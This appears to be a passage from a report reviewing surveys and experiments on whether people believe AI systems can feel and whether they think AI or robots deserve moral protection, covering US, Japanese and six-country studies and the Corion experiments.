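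The effect of everyday chatbots is probably smaller than 4.93 points. The researchers' settings ran from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 for the unaltered model, and they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28. If the five settings were evenly spaced, the warm and cold groups were 1.5 apart on average. If belief also rose linearly with warmth, going from 0 to 0.28 would add only about 1 point. This estimate is rough, because several other reactions in the study peaked at moderate warmth. But warmth could become a larger influence, because the 100 models tested became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. If a survey finds that belief in AI minds rose over that period, the rise might reflect a change in the chatbots rather than in how people judge them.

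The same experiment measured change during use by asking participants each week how connected and understood they felt, and whether the AI seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings. The combined score fell by an average of 1.7 points per week, or about 5 points between the first week and the fourth, and it fell faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to a warm AI still felt more understood overall, by about 10 points. Continued use can therefore weaken the impression that an AI understands its user, even though people are more willing to believe in AI consciousness after using a warm AI than a cold one. The Global Dialogues question combined feeling understood and believing in AI consciousness, so a yes answer does not distinguish them.

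### General attitudes moved more

Ipsos has tracked attitudes to AI internationally since before ChatGPT. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves and little movement since. The survey covers people's own feelings about AI, such as excitement and nervousness, and their views on AI's benefits, drawbacks and effects on their lives and work. In 2026, almost equal numbers said AI made them excited and said it made them nervous, and many felt both.

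People can grow excited or nervous about a tool that they think feels nothing, so this pattern doesn't show that belief in AI minds also jumped after ChatGPT and then levelled off. In AIMS, Americans came to see AI as significantly more threatening between 2021 and 2023, but the share who thought that sentient AI already existed barely changed.

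## Whether people think AI deserves moral protection

In the 2023 AIMS data from Anthis and colleagues, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect. A year later, 22% of Americans surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems without subjective experience. These results don't conflict, because the first question is about sentient AIs, which only 20% of AIMS respondents thought existed.

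Surveys can ask whether today's AI has moral standing, whether a sentient AI would have it, or whether the law should protect AI. Someone can consistently believe that a chatbot has no moral standing, that a machine able to suffer would have some, and that the law should protect neither.

The AIMS percentages are consistent with anywhere between 0% and 20% of Americans in 2023 believing both that sentient AIs deserve respect and that a sentient AI already existed. For ChatGPT specifically, the maximum is 10%, the share who thought it was sentient.

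### With and without subjective experience

Dreksler and colleagues asked the same people about both kinds of AI and four other groups. The table shows how many agreed that society should protect each group's welfare "for their own sake".

| Group | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
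| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Public support for protecting AI is nearly twice as high for an AI that has subjective experiences as for one that lacks them. At least 21 in every 100 respondents must have supported protecting the first but not the second. Asking people about both may have encouraged them to distinguish between the two, so the gap might be smaller if each person were asked about only one.

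The 22% is harder to explain, because an AI without subjective experience can't suffer or enjoy anything, so on many ethical theories it has no welfare to protect. Some respondents may think that intelligence or agency is enough for moral standing. Others may have read the question loosely. Dreksler and colleagues defined protecting a group's welfare as protecting its "rights, interests, and/or well-being". About half of the public agreed that society should do this for corporations, which have legal rights and financial interests but no feelings. If people read the question the same way for AI, some of the 43% may not have been concerned about the AI's feelings either.

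People are also much less willing to protect an AI with subjective experience than an animal. Among the public, 32% disagreed that society should protect such an AI, but only 3% disagreed about animals. Some people may think that only living things count morally, and some may have been unable to take the idea of a machine with experiences seriously. The survey's definition of subjective experience could also have lowered support, because it covered a system that can see but never suffers.

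The public's median answer was that they would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. Their median estimate of the probability that any such AI existed in 2024 was 5%, far below that threshold. Some philosophers and scientists argue for a much lower threshold, under which a realistic possibility of experience is enough to require precautions.

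### Rights, duties and bans

Dreksler and colleagues also asked what should follow if people were confident that an AI had subjective experience. About 340 members of the public answered each question.

| An AI with subjective experience should | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% |
| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 24% |
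| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy | 49% | 29% |
| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 33% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% |
| Be free to act outside others' control | 33% | 51% |

The public was much more willing to give such an AI duties than protection. This may be because many people picture it more as a powerful agent than as a potential victim. In support of this, 59% thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

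Small differences in wording matter here too. In AIMS, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while 49% in the later survey agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be respected "and treated the same as other people". The second statement adds equal treatment, which someone who would respect a sentient machine might not support.

Legal questions show a similar pattern. In AIMS, 38% supported giving sentient AIs legal rights. In the later survey, 48% supported legal protection from harm and 36% supported civil and political rights. People may associate "protection" with laws against cruelty to animals and "rights" with citizenship. The choice of panel probably doesn't explain the higher support for legal protection, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited on Prolific, where Pauketat and colleagues found less moral concern for AI in 2024 than in the main AIMS sample.

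In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter avoided some of this ambiguity by asking 1,061 US adults separately about general legal protection and legal personhood for AI that can feel pleasure or pain. A legal person, such as a company, can hold its own rights and duties. The law can also protect things that aren't legal persons, such as pets and historic buildings.

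Support for restricting AI development doesn't necessarily reflect concern for AI welfare. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% thought that developers should never build them. In the earlier AIMS survey, a majority supported banning sentient AI. People might favour a ban to spare machines from suffering or to protect people from machines, and neither survey's results distinguish between these motives. The 85% who wanted developers to introduce safeguards now can't be counted as supporters of AI welfare either, because the question didn't specify whom the safeguards would protect.

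### Mistreating robots in Japan and the United States

These surveys were all American. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan, all aged 60 or under. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot like these, from 1 ("completely acceptable") to 7 ("completely unacceptable"). The researchers adapted the scenes from a set of stories about people hurting other people.

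In seven of the scenes, the mistreatment is physical:

- firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods
- throwing a robot to the floor because it damaged the furniture
- leaving a robot outdoors in the rain
- throwing rocks at a robot working on a ranch
- jabbing a robot to make an audience laugh
- beating a robot with a spatula for failing at its job
- swerving a car to run over a robot at the roadside

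In the other six, someone insults or mocks a robot:

- making fun of robots that are cleaning dirty drains
- enjoying the sight of a person dumping a robot
- yelling at a robot about the bad food it made
- making fun of a robot for drawing badly
- telling a robot that other robots are much more attractive
- telling a robot that it is too ugly to stand at the entrance

None of these scenes mentions sentience, so the answers concern robots as people imagine them rather than a hypothetical machine that feels. But a person can find a scene unacceptable without thinking that the robot has moral standing. They may object to running over a robot because it destroys someone's property, or to a child throwing rocks at one because the child may learn to be cruel. Concern for property can't explain objections to the insults, and participants who objected to the physical attacks tended to object to the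 insults too. However, disapproval of bad manners or a cruel character could explain both objections. Asking whether the act wrongs the robot itself would test beliefs about its moral standing more directly.

Japanese participants gave moral care scores 0.54 standard deviations higher than Americans did. If the scores in each country are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. The published averages are standardised, so they don't show what share of either public finds it unacceptable to hit a robot.

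A general habit of choosing high numbers probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Japanese averages were lower than the American ones on five of the seven other scales and about the same on the other two. Japanese participants may have avoided the ends of the scales, since their answers were less spread out on seven of the eight scales, including moral care. That could have widened or narrowed the gap, depending on whether most people leaned towards "acceptable" or "unacceptable". After the panel company's quality checks, the researchers also removed 11% of the Americans but only 2% of the Japanese, for reasons such as missing or nonsensical answers.

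Stronger religious belief went with slightly less moral care for robots in the United States and slightly more in Japan.

Anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are superior to everything else and matter most, explains only about a seventh of the gap in moral care between the United States and Japan, based on figures from Ikari and colleagues, who call it the main driver. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and in the United States each standard deviation went with about 0.22 less moral care. Multiplying the two gives 0.07. The link was weaker in Japan, so using the Japanese figure would explain even less of the gap.

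The Japanese participants did not see more mind in the nonhuman world either. The researchers combined questions about treating objects as if they had souls with questions about the minds of machines, animals and nature, including whether the average robot has consciousness, and the two countries' average scores were almost identical. This fits the ten-country study, in which Japanese participants, like Americans, were among those who found the chatbot less humanlike. The combined score also covers cheetahs, mountains and old clothes, so it could hide a difference over robots, but these results give no reason to think that Japanese people care more about robots because they attribute more mind to them.

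Within Japan, people who saw more life and mind in nonhuman things showed more moral care for robots, with an association of 0.19 standard deviations. In the United States, the association was slightly negative, at −0.06. The scale measures a general outlook on nonhuman things, so the American result doesn't show that people care less about a robot when they think it can feel.

### Perceived sentience in six countries

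Studying that link directly requires asking about the mind and the moral standing of the same entity, as Jaeger and Bosten (2026) did in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*. They surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, recruited through Toloka, an online platform where people do small tasks for pay. In every country, perceived sentience was more strongly related to an entity's moral standing than the other mental capacities they measured, including agency.

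This agrees with the 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which the perceived capacity to feel predicted how painful people would find it to harm a character. Most earlier evidence came from Western participants, whereas Italy is the only Western European country among these six. The samples averaged 209 people per country and came from an online platform, so they have the same weaknesses as those in the other international studies. But some of these weaknesses affect correlations within a country less than comparisons of averages between countries. If everyone in Nigeria chose numbers half a point higher than they would have in Italy, the Nigerian average would rise, but the correlation between perceived sentience and moral standing would stay the same.

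Jaeger and Bosten introduce the question with the debates over abortion and eating meat, and applying their result to AI is an inference. It is reasonable, but a relationship that is strong across many kinds of entity may not hold among machines. If people think dogs feel a great deal and rocks feel nothing, and care about dogs more than rocks, the correlation will be high. But it would explain little about why someone would care more about one chatbot than another when both seem to feel almost nothing. In the American study of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues, AIs got higher ratings for moral concern than for experience, so perceived feeling can't have been the only influence on moral concern.

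The result also doesn't imply that countries where more people see feelings in AI will be more willing to protect it. Within each country, sentience could matter more to people than any other mental capacity, while law, custom or familiarity with robots could explain the differences between countries. People in Japan and the United States differed in their moral care for robots but not in their general tendency to see minds in nonhuman things.

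### Caring first and seeing a mind second

People may decide that something deserves protection because they think it feels, or they may come to think it feels because they already care about it, and either would produce the same correlation between the two views.

Research on animals gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* cites work linking eating meat and using animals in laboratories to denying that animals are sentient. Someone who benefits from using an animal has a motive to believe it feels little. The same motive could affect someone who makes a chatbot work all day, while someone fond of a companion chatbot has a motive to believe the opposite.

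Some experiments on artificial characters also suggest this. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites one in which people attributed a mind and a capacity for pain to digital avatars after someone had harmed them. It also cites the research in which imagining kind treatment of a robot led people to attribute more of a mind to it.

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared how 415 children and 156 adults regarded a boy, a humanoid robot and other targets. Children generally thought the robot had a mental life and moral standing. Older children were more likely to deny that it could feel, and they also gave it less moral standing. They may have given it less moral standing because they had learned that robots don't feel, but older children also know more about machines in other ways and have had longer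 to pick up adult attitudes.

Researchers can test whether beliefs about a machine affect moral concern for it by changing those beliefs and then measuring how much people care. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Intelligences*, 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm AIs whose descriptions differed in 11 features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature contributes when several vary at once. Expressing emotion and making moral judgements were among the most influential features. Expressing emotion suggests feeling, though a machine could display an emotion without having it. Making moral judgements is a form of agency, so perceived feeling is probably not the only source of moral concern.

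### Telling people that an AI can feel

Janet Pauketat and three colleagues tested sentience more directly in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. The first experiment varied autonomy, so that Corion either could or could not turn itself on and choose its own goals. The second varied sentience, so that Corion either had moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room, or felt nothing. The third and fourth varied both.

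All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and said how much they agreed with statements about AI in general, for example that "robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" and that damaging them without their consent is wrong. Unlike the main AIMS statements, these do not include the word "sentient".

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each description raised agreement with the statements about moral treatment. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

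| Experiment | Participants | Described as autonomous | Described as sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.24 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Describing Corion as sentient raised moral consideration, which is good evidence that believing a machine has feelings can cause moral concern. In the second experiment, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), but a separate measure of whether fairness applies to AIs rose by a similar amount and was narrowly significant. Both measures rose clearly in the two larger experiments.

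The effects on people's views about how to treat AI were small, however. In the second experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived sentience from 6 to 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, but agreement with the moral statements rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

The choice of statements may explain much of this. Participants learned that one imaginary assistant, Corion, had feelings, and then answered questions about robots and AIs in general. Someone could decide it was wrong to make Corion work overtime without changing their mind about ChatGPT or a robot vacuum cleaner. The experiments therefore measured how far concern for one machine spreads to others, and the effect on concern for Corion itself could have been much larger. Asking whether Corion's boss had wronged it would have tested this.

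Autonomy also raised moral consideration, and in the fourth experiment its effect was nearly as large as that of sentience. This may be partly because people assumed that an autonomous AI could feel. In the first experiment, people who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, although the description was about its independence and goals. In the second, people who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. The third and fourth experiments separated the traits better by stating explicitly whether Corion had each one, and each trait still had an effect. In the fourth, moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither trait, but it was not significantly higher with both traits than with one.

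Support for banning advanced AI did not show the same pattern as moral consideration. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for a ban in the second experiment, decreased it in the third and had no significant effect in the fourth.

All participants in the Corion experiments were US adults recruited through Prolific, so the results can't show that perceived sentience causes moral concern in other countries. Jaeger and Bosten found a link between perceived sentience and moral standing in six other countries, but only as a correlation. Repeating the Corion experiments in Japan would be especially useful. If Japanese participants started with more concern for AI than US participants even when Corion felt nothing, that would suggest their concern depends less on whether a machine seems to have feelings.
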